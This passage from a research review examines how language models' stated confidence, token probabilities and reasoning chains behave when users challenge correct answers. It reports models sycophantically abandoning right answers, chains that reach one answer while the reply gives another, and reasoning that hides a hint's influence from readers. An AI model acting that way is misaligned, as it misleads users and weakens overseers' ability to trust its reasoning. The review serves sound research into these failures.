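Li and colleagues argue that random scores should work because they spread protection evenly across answers, while real scores protect the confident answers, which need it least, and leave the fragile ones exposed. But CARG as described has no threshold above which an answer gets protection. It only gives the model a number, which the model may or may not take into account. Li and colleagues also compare random scores to dropout, which disables random parts of a neural network during training so that it doesn't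 rely too heavily on any of them. This comparison explains little because CARG involves no training.

High confidence scores can't be the whole reason for CARG's failure either. In *Firm or Fickle?*, GPT-4o's scores averaged between 97% and 99% in nearly every round, higher than GPT-5.1's, and CARG appeared to work. A more likely reason is that GPT-5.1 had little room to improve, since it already kept its correct answer in 98.5% of replies. If CARG had halved the rate at which GPT-5.1 gave up correct answers, as it roughly did for GPT-4o, the improvement would have been less than one percentage point.

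The design also cannot show the benefit of an accurate score. When every challenged answer is right, a constant score of 100% should help more than a perfectly calibrated score, which would be low for some correct guesses.

### Stated confidence and persuasion

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) looked at stated confidence instead. They tested six chat models, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech. They kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% token-probability confidence, to exclude questions that were doubtful from the start.

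Each model then received up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote most of these arguments. For example, one message argued that identical twins can be of different sexes by claiming that the National Institute of Genetics had documented such cases. After each message, the researchers asked the original question again but left this check out of the conversation, so the model's reply could not affect later rounds. They measured robustness as the share of questions on which the model did not go from right to wrong within the four messages.

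In one version of the experiment, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. These ratings are the models' own statements, not token probabilities. Models tended to abandon an answer within two messages if they had first rated it 1 to 3, and held out longer if they had rated it 4 or 5. Huang and colleagues conclude that low initial confidence predicts vulnerability.

The study reports average curves but no correlation or AUROC, so it is unclear how well the rating predicts which answers will change. A high rating did not guarantee that a model would keep its answer, since the answers that changed had an average initial rating of 4.2 out of 5. Robustness also varied widely between models. Without a request for confidence or any extra persuasion technique, it averaged 71.7% for GPT-4o mini and 3.5% for the small Llama. If the curves pool all the models, a weak model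 that gives low ratings and yields to every challenge could produce the pattern even if its ratings didn't predict which of its own answers were more likely to change.

Psychologists have found that people who are clear about their attitudes resist persuasion better, so Huang and colleagues tested whether asking models to rate their confidence would make them more robust. On average, asking for the rating lowered robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. That count alone is not strong evidence, because if the rating had no effect and each combination were an independent coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time.

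Some of the individual results are more convincing. The largest Qwen model became less robust on all three question sets under every persuasion technique, by 6 to 25 points. GPT-4o mini's robustness fell by 18.7 points on average. Most of the increases in robustness came from the small Llama model and Mistral 7B, which started as the two least robust models, so their scores had little room to fall.

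Huang and colleagues suggest that rating an answer may bring out hidden uncertainty, or that producing the number may interfere with keeping the answer. They had no control in which the models rated something irrelevant, such as the length of the question, so they can't distinguish these explanations from an effect of the reply format. A format effect seems possible in the most extreme case, where the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's robustness on hate speech fell from 61.1% to 4.9%.

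Telling models to maintain correct answers against persuasive arguments worked much better than asking for their confidence. On a smaller set of questions, chosen because models had given up correct answers to them, the instruction raised GPT-4o mini's robustness from 60.1% to 95.0%, while asking for its confidence lowered it to 46.0%. The instruction helped all six models, but it may also make them reject sound arguments, which the experiment didn't include.

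## What happens to a model's confidence during the argument?

A model's stated confidence usually changes little during an argument, even when the model gives up a correct answer, so users can learn little from it about whether the change was a mistake. Signals computed from the model's internals change more, but they often move in different directions in the same conversation. Most of this evidence comes from chat models or from reasoning models set to reason very little.

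### A number that hardly moves

One part of GRIP replaced the user's challenge with other models' answers, and each model stated its confidence, from 0 to 1, with its first and second answers. Jawaid and colleagues found that no model's mean stated confidence changed by more than 0.079 in any condition. The models' answers changed far more than their confidence did. When three invented models unanimously contradicted GPT-5.6 Luna, it gave up 66% of its correct answers, yet its mean confidence rose from 0.917 to 0.951.

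These averages cover every question, including those where the model kept its answer or corrected a mistake. The paper breaks them down by model and condition but not by outcome. Its published rates imply that Luna was right on about 25% of these questions at first. The invented models were right whenever Luna was wrong, so they caused about 1,320 corrections and 330 capitulations in 1,985 conversations. Luna's accuracy therefore rose from about 25% to 75%, while its stated confidence rose by 3 points.

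An average like this could hide a fall in confidence on the capitulations, which made up about 17% of the conversations, but there is a limit to how large that fall could be. Suppose Luna had stated 100% confidence in every other conversation. Its mean confidence $x$ after a capitulation would then satisfy

$$0.834 \times 1 + 0.166\,x = 0.951,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.70$. If Luna's confidence was lower elsewhere, $x$ must have been higher. So Luna stated at least 70% confidence, on average, in the wrong answers it had just adopted. The same calculation sets no useful limit for Claude Sonnet 5, whose mean confidence was only 0.67. In one published example, a model that gave up a correct answer and a model that kept it both stated 0.99 before and after.

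In the part of GRIP where a user disputed the answer, the models gave no confidence with their first answers, so their confidence before and after the dispute cannot be compared. Only about half of the Gemini 3.8 Flash conversations had a usable confidence figure at both points, because the output limit cut many replies short.

### Confidence in the answers that changed

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) tested language models as judges of other responses, challenged their verdicts, and looked only at the verdicts that changed. When a judge reversed its verdict, its stated confidence fell in 81% of cases, by 4.9 points on average. Appeals to authority reversed 74% of verdicts and lowered confidence by 7.1 points. But every rating stayed between 70 and 100, so a user would have to compare the ratings from before and after the challenge to notice the drop.

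In the persuasion study by Huang and colleagues, the six chat models' confidence partly predicted when they would change an answer. Confidence fell most steeply for answers that changed early and stayed highest for answers that remained the same through all four messages. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen was an exception, because the answers it kept began with a mean rating of 2.85 out of 5, lower than the 3.59 to 4.01 for answers it later changed.

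A fall in the model's confidence would be a useful warning only if it happened more often when the user was wrong. Testing this requires varying both what the user's messages say and whether the user is right.

### Disagreement and a supplied answer

Users often disagree and suggest a different answer in the same message. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the disagreement from the suggested answer and tracked four confidence signals through the same conversations. The main experiments used instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered a short question and then received one of several follow-up messages. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model, which initially answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly.

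| Second message | Right answers lost, of 119 | Wrong answers corrected, of 81 | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 5 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Agrees | 8 | 2 | −0.10 |
| Disagrees, names no answer | 71 | 12 | −0.16 |
| States the correct answer | 10 | 57 | −0.08 |
| Disagrees and states the correct answer | 15 | 65 | −0.15 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | −0.14 |
| Disagrees and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 | −0.17 |

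(Most of the losses after a user disagreed and stated the correct answer were scoring errors, not real changes from right to wrong.)

Stating the correct answer without disagreeing fixed far more errors (57) than disagreeing alone (12). Other models behaved similarly. Across the twelve combinations of model and question set that the paper tabulates, disagreeing and stating the correct answer fixed 48 to 116 errors per 200 questions, while asking again fixed at most 11.

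Disagreement alone made Qwen drop 71 of its 119 right answers, almost as many as a wrong answer alone did and more than twice as many as disagreement combined with a wrong answer. Tran concludes that the supplied answer changes the model's answer and the user's stance does not, but this is too strong for answers that were right at first. A supplied answer largely determined what the model switched to, but disagreement was enough to make it switch. A user who only told this model that it was wrong would lose about six right answers for every error corrected.

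The request to answer again also told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, which could have made the model look more stable than it was. But when the message was only "Again, briefly.", the model still went from right to wrong on just 12 questions and from wrong to right on 4.

### Four signals in one conversation

Besides stated confidence, Tran recorded the likelihood of the answer (the length-adjusted token-probability score), P(True) and the output of a probe. The probe had learned to predict correctness from the activations behind the model's first answers, and stayed unchanged when applied to the second answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average changes were:

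| Second message | Stated confidence | Answer likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Disagrees and states a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Disagrees and states the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence fell whatever the user said. It fell almost as much when the user supplied the correct answer as when the user supplied a wrong one, even though supplying the correct answer raised accuracy from 59.5% to 84.5%. Anyone who treated the fall as a warning would therefore have distrusted the corrected answers too. Before the experiment, Tran had predicted that misleading persuasion would raise stated confidence, and reports that the prediction failed. The consistent fall was specific to this model. In Phi-4, another chat model, stated confidence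 rose after all four kinds of message.

Answer likelihood rose when the model repeated itself, probably because text already in the conversation is easier to predict. The probe's score rose when the model kept an answer, even a wrong one. When the model was asked to answer again and kept a wrong answer, the probe's score rose by 0.38, while P(True) rose by 0.01. On questions the probe was not trained on, this pattern still appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and, with cleaned-up answers, in Llama-3-8B, but not in the other four models.

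P(True) changed mainly when the user contradicted the model with a wrong answer. When the model gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so it would have flagged most of these switches. Its AUROC was 0.85 before the misleading message and 0.86 after it, while the AUROC of answer likelihood fell from 0.85 to 0.63 and that of the probe fell from 0.85 to 0.65. However, chat users can't see P(True), and these figures come from one small model.

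The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.73 under the same message, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.497 to 0.375. Although both measures improved, the model became more underconfident. Its mean stated confidence fell 18 points, from 28% to 10%, while its accuracy fell 15 points, from 59% to 44%.

Qwen2.5-7B also expressed doubt too often when it was allowed to decline to answer. Given that option after a second request, it declined on 94% of the questions it had answered wrong both times, but also on 62% of those it had answered right both times.

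The study provides no usable stated confidence for a reasoning model. It included Qwen3-8B, but the confidence score appeared in the model's chain of thought, and the software failed to read it in 96% of the replies that the output limit cut short.

### Calibration error at each turn

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration separately at each turn of a conversation. Its measure, ECE@T, is the expected calibration error (ECE) computed only from the answers given at turn $T$. Turn 1 is the model's first answer, and turn 2 is its reply to the first persuasive message. An ECE computed over the whole conversation could hide a change between the two. The researchers tested three instruction-tuned models and no reasoning models. The table shows ECE at turns 1 and 2 on TriviaQA.

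| Model | Answer likelihood | Stated confidence | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 → 0.264 | 0.220 → 0.417 | 0.229 → 0.325 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.241 → 0.334 | 0.436 → 0.582 | 0.314 → 0.383 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.102 → 0.155 | 0.264 → 0.309 | 0.257 → 0.274 |

Across three question sets, these signals became worse calibrated in 25 of 27 comparisons. This is partly due to the design, since misleading messages lower accuracy and any overconfident signal that doesn't also fall will have a larger error. In 23.7% of the conversations where Llama's answer likelihood rose at the second turn, its answer had gone from right to wrong, so a rise clearly doesn't mean the answer has improved. It's unclear whether a rise makes a capitulation more likely, because the paper doesn't give the corresponding share for conversations where the likelihood fell.

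*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that models which abandoned a correct answer typically gave the wrong one a token probability near 1. Even when the original answer had a probability above 0.99, the models gave it up 52% to 70% of the time after a cue with no stated source. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards restored none of the lost answers, because this kind of rescaling cannot change the order of the options.

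Persuasion raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence in the study by Zhang and colleagues but lowered it in Tran's, although both used questions from the same trivia collection. The two studies used different prompts, and Tran's elicited unusually low confidence for a chat model. ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so one study may have found overconfidence and the other underconfidence.

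### Changes without any evidence

A long conversation could change a model's confidence even if nobody argued with it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested this with two guessing games in which the model received one clue per turn. In some conversations, they replaced the latest clue with an exchange such as "Is this a valid hint?" and "Yes." Confidence should not have changed, because the exchange revealed nothing about the answer.

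The study covered four instruction-tuned models, none of them a reasoning model, and measured confidence in five ways in each game. The empty exchange changed confidence significantly in 18 of the 40 comparisons, and a real clue did so in 27. In the game of guessing a city, the empty exchange raised P(True) by about 12 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 15 points in Qwen2.5 72B. Stated confidence mostly moved by less than 5 points. It also didn't reliably track real clues, and fell by 9 points in Qwen2.5 7B after a real clue.

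Zhang and colleagues prefer their own measure, which is the probability a model gives to the statement that the clues so far are enough to settle the answer. In the city game, this probability fell from 14% to 3% for Llama 3.1 70B after an exchange that added no information. They consider the fall a strength because the measure penalizes useless hints. But the model still had the earlier clues, so the evidence was as sufficient as before and the probability should not have changed.

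Newer models' stated confidence appears steadier. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked confidence over five turns in which the models' answers weren't challenged. Confidence fell by 3.2 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, mainly on open-ended questions, and changed by less than 1 point in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models can reason, but the comparison used only 15 measurements per model and doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. On factual and technical questions, confidence was already between 98% and 100%, so it had almost no room to rise.

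### Debates in which both sides expect to win

Opposition can also make a model more confident. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten models, including the reasoning models QwQ-32B, o3-mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Each debate had three rounds, and each model privately stated its chance of winning after every speech it gave. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches, which the models wrote without seeing their opponent's case, and rose to 83.3% after the closing speeches.

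These figures are too high regardless of who won each debate. One side wins and the other loses, so the average chance of winning across both sides is always 50%. The gap between stated confidence and that average grew from 22.9 to 33.3 points. In 61.7% of debates, both sides ended with a stated chance of at least 75%. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, which overstates the point. Each debater made its estimate without seeing the other's latest speech, so two well-calibrated debaters with different information could occasionally both be that confident, but their confidence would still average 50% across many debates.

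The reasoning models' confidence rose about as much as the other models' did. Their stated chance of winning rose by an average of 9.5 points (14.1 in QwQ, 7.3 in R1-Distill-Qwen and 7.0 in o3-mini), compared with 10.6 for the other seven models. The largest rise was 20.8 points, in the chat model Gemma 3 27B.

When each model debated a copy of itself and the prompt gave its chance of winning as exactly 50%, average confidence across all ten models still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. But o3-mini and QwQ ended where they had started, and R1-Distill-Qwen rose by only 1.8 points, while the other seven models rose by about 10 points on average. The sample is small, since each model took part in only six of these debates, on both sides. The result suggests that reasoning models can stick to a probability given in the prompt, but not that they can work out the right one themselves.

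Confidence rose less, by about 3 points (from 67.0% to 70.1%), when the models were asked to consider why their opponent might win. The prompts in the main experiment assigned each model a side to argue, and the motions had no correct answer. A model defending its own answer to a factual question hasn't been assigned a side, so its confidence may not rise in the same way.

### The evidence on reasoning models

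GRIP and the debates provide the most direct evidence on reasoning models. Among the five GRIP models that reasoned at low effort, mean stated confidence changed by less than 0.05 when three invented models contradicted them. In the debates, three earlier reasoning models became more confident as they faced opposing arguments. Neither study measured average stated confidence on the correct answers that a model gave up.

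The results for answer likelihood, P(True) and probes come mainly from small chat models, so applying them to reasoning models is an inference. Answer likelihood will probably be at least as poor a guide in reasoning models, because a reasoning model that changes its answer usually states the new one in its chain of thought before giving it to the user. P(True) is harder to predict. If the model has its new chain of thought in context when it judges the answer, the arguments there could keep P(True) high, even though Qwen2.5-7B's fell sharply.

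Stated confidence may also recover quickly after a switch. The reasoning models in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* rated each answer with their chain of thought in view. After a challenge, a new chain of thought might support the wrong answer, which could restore the model's confidence. The study included no challenges, so it doesn't show this happening. A direct test would challenge reasoning models at full effort and compare their stated confidence before and after each capitulation, with corrections and unchanged answers analyzed separately.

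## When the answer flips, has the reasoning changed too?

When the reasoning model Qwen3-32B first gave up a correct multiple-choice answer under challenge, its chain of thought still reached the correct answer about half the time. The model gave up far fewer answers with its reasoning on than with it off. A later study of five other models found almost no mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. The size of this mismatch depends heavily on how researchers decide what a chain of thought concludes.

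### Comparing the chain with the answer

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* comes from the three researchers who challenged nine reasoning models eight times in a row. Here they put the same eight types of challenge, in random order, to open models whose chains they could read. After each challenge they recorded whether the model's reply gave the right answer and whether its chain had reached the right answer. To read the chains they used Qwen3-32B again, as a judge. It saw neither the question nor the correct answer, and named the letter the chain ended on or reported no clear conclusion. There are four possible combinations:

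| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain right** | The model keeps its answer | Flip against a correct chain |
| **Chain wrong** | Right answer despite a wrong chain | Both wrong |

An ordinary flip rate treats both cases in the right-hand column as the same event.

Qwen3-32B correctly answered C, between two folds at the back of the mouth, to a question about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. When the user asked, "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again and ended its reasoning with "The answer is C", but its reply gave D, "at all three sites". In its new reasoning, the model also attributed its own first answer to the user.

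For each question the model got right at first and wrong later, the researchers looked at the reasoning chain behind the first wrong answer. On MT-Consistency, a set of 700 general-knowledge questions with four options each, the chain was still right in 34 of 67 flips (50.7%). The share was 50.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder set with up to ten options. It was 55.1% when the model answered the MT-Consistency questions without seeing any options, so the mismatch isn't just a matter of writing the wrong option letter.

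The MMLU-Pro share of flips with a correct chain comes from 40 flips. With the reported flip rate of 17.5%, that implies about 229 correct first answers to 700 questions, which is implausibly low for this model. The researchers may have used a subset of the questions, or they may have left out flips whose chains reached no clear conclusion, in which case the true share is below half.

As a check on the judge, GPT-4o labeled 100 chains from flips where the judge had found that the chain reached the correct answer but the model gave a wrong one. GPT-4o chose the same letter as the judge for 86 chains, found no clear conclusion in 13, and chose a different letter for one. It agreed with the judge on 99 of 100 chains behind correct answers, so the chains behind the flips were less decisive. Counting only the labels GPT-4o confirmed would lower the MT-Consistency share from 51% to roughly 43%.

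Both judges received at most 6,000 characters of each chain, or about 1,000 words. If this limit cut off the end of a long chain, reasoning that changed late would appear correct throughout. GPT-4o couldn't have detected this, because it received the same shortened text.

### What switching reasoning on does

The researchers ran the same questions with Qwen3-32B's reasoning switched on and off. Multiplying the flip rate by the share of flips with a correct chain gives the rate of each kind of flip, as a percentage of the questions the model first got right:

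| | MT-Consistency, off | MT-Consistency, on | MMLU-Pro, off | MMLU-Pro, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flips, per conversation | 30.1% | 12.0% | 37.1% | 17.5% |
| Share of flips with a correct chain | 12.8% | 50.7% | 14.6% | 50.0% |
| Flips against a correct chain | 3.9% | 6.1% | 5.4% | 8.8% |
| Flips in which the chain failed too | 26.2% | 5.9% | 31.7% | 8.8% |

Reasoning mostly helped preserve correct answers. On MT-Consistency, flips in which the reasoning chain also failed fell by about 20 percentage points, while flips in which the chain was correct rose by about 2. With roughly 560 to 600 correct first answers in each condition, the margin of error on the rise is about 2.5 points, so there may have been no rise.

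The researchers conclude that reasoning creates the gap between chain and answer, citing a rise from 12.8% to 50.7% in the share of flips that go against a correct chain. But most of that rise would have happened without any additional flips of this kind, because reasoning prevented most of the others. Had flips against a correct chain stayed at 3.9% while the rest fell to 5.9%, the first kind would still have made up roughly 40% of all flips.

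### Is a separate channel the cause?

A more basic problem with the comparison is that with reasoning off, there is no separate chain for the judge to read. The paper doesn't say what the judge read instead, but only the reply was available. A judge reading a reply that ends in "the answer is D" will nearly always report D, so the "chain" and the answer almost have to agree.

A model can also reason in its reply when its separate thinking channel is off. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged the smaller Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off and let it reply at length before reading its final answer. Given up to 1,024 tokens, the model typically wrote about 400. It corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, compared with 12.3% and 8.4% when it had only 96 tokens. After the challenge, accuracy rose by 5.7 points with long replies and fell by 1.3 with short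 ones. Qwen3's thinking switch therefore changes where the model reasons as well as how much.

When a model writes its reasoning and answer in a single text, it can also argue for one answer and end with another. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, asked models to reason step by step after a user or a professor had suggested a wrong answer. They examined the reasoning of three chat models that adopted the suggestion. On questions with a correct answer, the reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, before the model switched abruptly to the suggested one. A judge looking for the text's conclusion would probably pick the last answer and record that the reasoning had failed too. If the switch came in a separate reply, the same behaviour would count as a changed answer after correct reasoning.

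Results from two other models fit the idea that a separate reasoning channel matters, but the samples are tiny. In GPT-OSS-20B, which has such a channel, the chain was still right in 12 of 14 flips on MT-Consistency and 9 of 17 on MMLU-Pro. The researchers turned off Gemma 4 31B's thinking mode and asked it to reason in its reply, and that reasoning was still right in 4 of 21 flips on MT-Consistency and 2 of 9 on MMLU-Pro. This comparison has the same measurement problem as the one within Qwen.

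An earlier version of the experiment, which used a fixed order of challenges and a different judge, covered five sizes of Qwen3. The share of flips with a correct chain was higher with reasoning on at every size, though the margins of error overlapped at the smallest. With reasoning off, the share ranged from 15% to 40%, so the reply's reasoning doesn't always agree with its answer. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the share was 69% with reasoning on and 23% with it off, well above the main experiment's 51% and 13%. A fairer comparison would remove the final answer from both kinds of text before the judge reads them.

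On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, Qwen3-32B gave up only 4.3% of its correct answers, and the reasoning chain was still right in 8 of 25 flips (32%). The researchers argue that the answer has little room to differ from the chain because it is the last step of the calculation. This is plausible, but with 25 flips the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 52%.

### The probability of the right letter

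To find out where the wrong letter comes from, the researchers looked at the position immediately after Qwen3-32B's chain, which they called the answer slot. They added a short opening for an answer there and read the probability of each possible letter.

| Chain | Answer the model gave | Replies | Mean probability of the right letter | Right letter most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 200 | 0.96 | 98.0% |
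| Right | Wrong | 80 | 0.82 | 83.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 197 | 0.05 | 1.5% |

In 84% of the cases where the model's answer flipped despite a correct reasoning chain, the right letter was the most probable one at the answer slot, yet the model then gave a wrong answer. The result held with four different openings, including the model's own. The researchers conclude that the model has the right answer available but something overrides it as the model writes the reply.

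In the bottom row of the table, where the chain was wrong but the model answered correctly, the slot favoured a wrong letter almost every time. This supports a simpler reading, that an immediate answer follows the chain whether the chain is right or wrong. The probe therefore mainly confirms the conclusion the judge found in the chain, and doesn't show what the model "really" believed. This helps support the judge's labels, particularly if the probe used the whole chain and not just the first 6,000 characters.

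The final answer can depart from the chain because the model reasons further in its reply. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, rewrote the conclusions of chains and had six open reasoning models answer either immediately or after writing an explanation. On graduate-level science questions, the immediate and explained answers differed in 16% to 51% of cases, depending on the model, even though no user disputed anything. The immediate answers usually matched the rewritten conclusion more often. In one example, the chain ended on B and the model immediately answered B, but it chose A after writing an explanation. Further reasoning in the reply can't explain the tonsil case, where the reply opened with the wrong answer.

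Chance may also explain some of the mismatches. Even when the reasoning and the answer were both right, the wrong letters had a combined probability of about 4% at the point where the model writes its answer. If the model samples its answer from such probabilities, it will occasionally write a wrong letter after sound reasoning, and eight challenges give it eight chances to do so. The study had no control in which the user only repeated the question, so it is unclear how many of these flips the challenges caused. Mismatches also occur without pressure. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) found them in transcripts of AI safety evaluations for every model it examined, at rates that varied with the task and the answer format.

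The researchers blame the user's suggestions, reporting that most of the harm came in the sixth and seventh rounds, when the user names a wrong letter. But they say they shuffled the challenges for every question, so those rounds should not have contained any particular type of challenge. They may mean the sixth and seventh challenges on their list, which do name a wrong answer. But in the tonsil case, the user named no answer.

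### Why matching the answer to the chain lowered accuracy

If the chain is often right when the answer is wrong, an obvious fix is to make the answer match the chain. The researchers tried this by having the model write a new reply, based on the letter the chain had reached, whenever the judge found that the chain and the answer disagreed.

| | MT-Consistency | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten replies that became right | 13% | 19% |
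| Rewritten replies that became wrong | 56% | 35% |
| Change in final accuracy, points | −2.6 | −1.7 |
| Change in flip rate, points | +11.2 | +9.3 |

On arithmetic the repair made almost no difference, since there were few mismatches to act on.

The researchers explain that a chain written under pressure mentions both the right option and the one the user suggested, so a model told to match that chain picks up the user's option about as often as the right one. They argue that the repair acted in the right places, because GPT-4o had confirmed the judge's labels.

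The repair has another fault. It always changed the answer to match the chain, but a disagreement between the two doesn't show which is wrong. A rewrite can only make an answer wrong if it was right before, so on MT-Consistency at least 56% of the replies that triggered a rewrite already had the right answer, while the judge had found a different one in the chain. GPT-4o's check did not cover right answers with wrong chains, which are the cases the repair damages.

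*CORA* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that reason about images, without user pressure. When the reasoning and the final answer disagreed, the answer was right more often, so always trusting the reasoning would have lowered accuracy there too.

### A near-replication with the opposite result

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It tested five multimodal models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.2 Reasoning, on questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs. When a model answered correctly, the user claimed a specific wrong answer in one of five ways, such as a flat assertion or an appeal to authority. In the two-turn version, where the models could see their earlier reasoning, they adopted the wrong answer in 11% to 54% of cases, depending on the model.

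A panel of language models judged whether the reasoning had changed to agree with the user and whether the answer had. In the two-turn version, the two rates differed by only 0.77 points on average. Reasoning and answer nearly always changed together, but in about half of Qwen3-32B's flips, one changed without the other.

Differences in method may explain some of this. Islam and colleagues' judges saw the user's claim, the reasoning and the answer together, which could have encouraged them to give the reasoning and the answer the same label. They also counted reasoning as having given in if it made concessions to the user, even if it didn't end on the user's answer. Some of Qwen3-32B's less decisive chains might have been counted the same way. The tasks and models also differed, and the user always named a wrong answer.

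Islam and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning drives the answer. They took cases in which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure. The image and the user's claim stayed in place, and the model wrote only a final answer. On the mathematical problems, 79.2% of the answers became correct again. On yes-or-no questions about pathology images, only 31.4% did.

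So in more than two thirds of the pathology cases, the model still sided with the user after being given its own correct reasoning. These are flips against a correct chain, produced on purpose. The contrast with mathematics also fits the low rate on GSM8K, because an answer that comes out of a calculation seems to follow the reasoning more closely than a yes-or-no judgement does. (The researchers chose the cases in which models gave way most readily, so the rates don't apply to flips in general.)

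This replacement worked better than rewriting the answer to match the reasoning produced under pressure, at least in mathematics. But the test used only questions the model had first answered correctly. If the model's first answer had been wrong, restoring its earlier reasoning would bring the mistake back.

### Can a reader see the model deferring?

In small reasoning models, the chain itself often turns towards the user, and it does so early. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each had a conversation in which the user shared a worry or a personal story and then suggested a wrong answer to a science question. Duszenko cut the chain before and after each sentence $s_k$, had the model finish it 20 times from each cut, and compared the accuracy:

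$$\text{importance}(s_k) = \text{accuracy}(s_1,\dots,s_{k-1}) - \text{accuracy}(s_1,\dots,s_k)$$

A sentence with an importance of 0.5 or more commits the model to the wrong answer. In one case, a user whose grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami suggested that tidal waves were typical of plate boundaries. The model favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until its fifth sentence mentioned the village. The odds then went from about 220 to 1 in favour of the right answer to 11 to 1 against it.

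In the 8-billion-parameter model, 87% of the chains that ended in agreement with the user contained at least one sentence that changed accuracy this much, compared with 13% of the chains that ended correctly. Some difference is expected because the model could usually answer these questions, which left little room for a sentence to raise its accuracy by 50 points. The sentences that committed the model to agreeing with the user clustered 5% to 15% of the way through the chain. The word "user" was ten times as common in them as in sentences that committed the model to the right answer, so a reader would often have had a clue.

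Larger models usually mention the person they defer to, but they don't always disclose that person's influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 2,037 cases in which open reasoning models followed a wrong hint attributed to a professor. Words such as "professor" and "expert" appeared in both the reasoning chain and the reply in 58.8% of cases, only in the chain in 38.7%, and in neither in 2.4%. Someone reading only the reply would have seen no such mention in about two cases in five.

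A companion study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), used language models to judge whether the chain acknowledged the hint's influence, and found that it did in only 53.9% of cases. A chain can mention the professor and then present the answer as independent reasoning. Different methods of classifying these chains agreed barely more often than chance. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports a similar rate, 43.6%, for hints that appeal to a model's tendency to please the user. All of these hints came with the question, so the studies don't show how openly a model defers after it has already given its own answer.

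When a model changes its answer, its explanation may stay much the same. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed eight models documents that contradicted what they had learned. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two different prompts. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the explanations for opposite answers had a similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the answer stayed the same and 0.140 for explanations of unrelated questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki as an astronomer who discovered comets and taught guitar, both when it accepted and when it rejected a document calling him a politician.

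This measure compares the topics and wording of two texts, so two explanations can score high even if they reach opposite conclusions. A high score doesn't show that the reasoning still supported the original answer. In the three models that exposed their internal reasoning, that reasoning was less similar between opposite answers (0.709) than the explanations shown to the user were (0.787). Most of this gap came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so at least in that model, the visible explanation hid part of the change.

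## Can training or prompting make confidence reliable under challenge?

Training can make a reasoning model's stated confidence much more accurate on first answers, and other training can help models handle challenges better, but no study has shown that one method does both. Researchers have tested the best calibration methods for reasoning models only on single answers. Most methods for handling challenges were developed for chat models, and some of them keep models from abandoning correct answers but also make them less likely to correct wrong ones.

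### Why rewarding only correct answers doesn't calibrate confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so a right answer gets 1 whether that confidence is 20% or 99%. This reward also favors guessing over declining to answer, because a guess sometimes gets 1 and declining never does.

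Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

If the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $q = p$. Suppose $p$ is 0.6. A model that states 95% earns 0.36 − 0.1225 = 0.2375 on average, while a model that states 60% earns the full 0.36.

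The $p^2$ term also rewards accuracy, since a calibrated model gets a higher expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone would not ensure this, because a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, while a calibrated 60% incurs an average penalty of 0.24.

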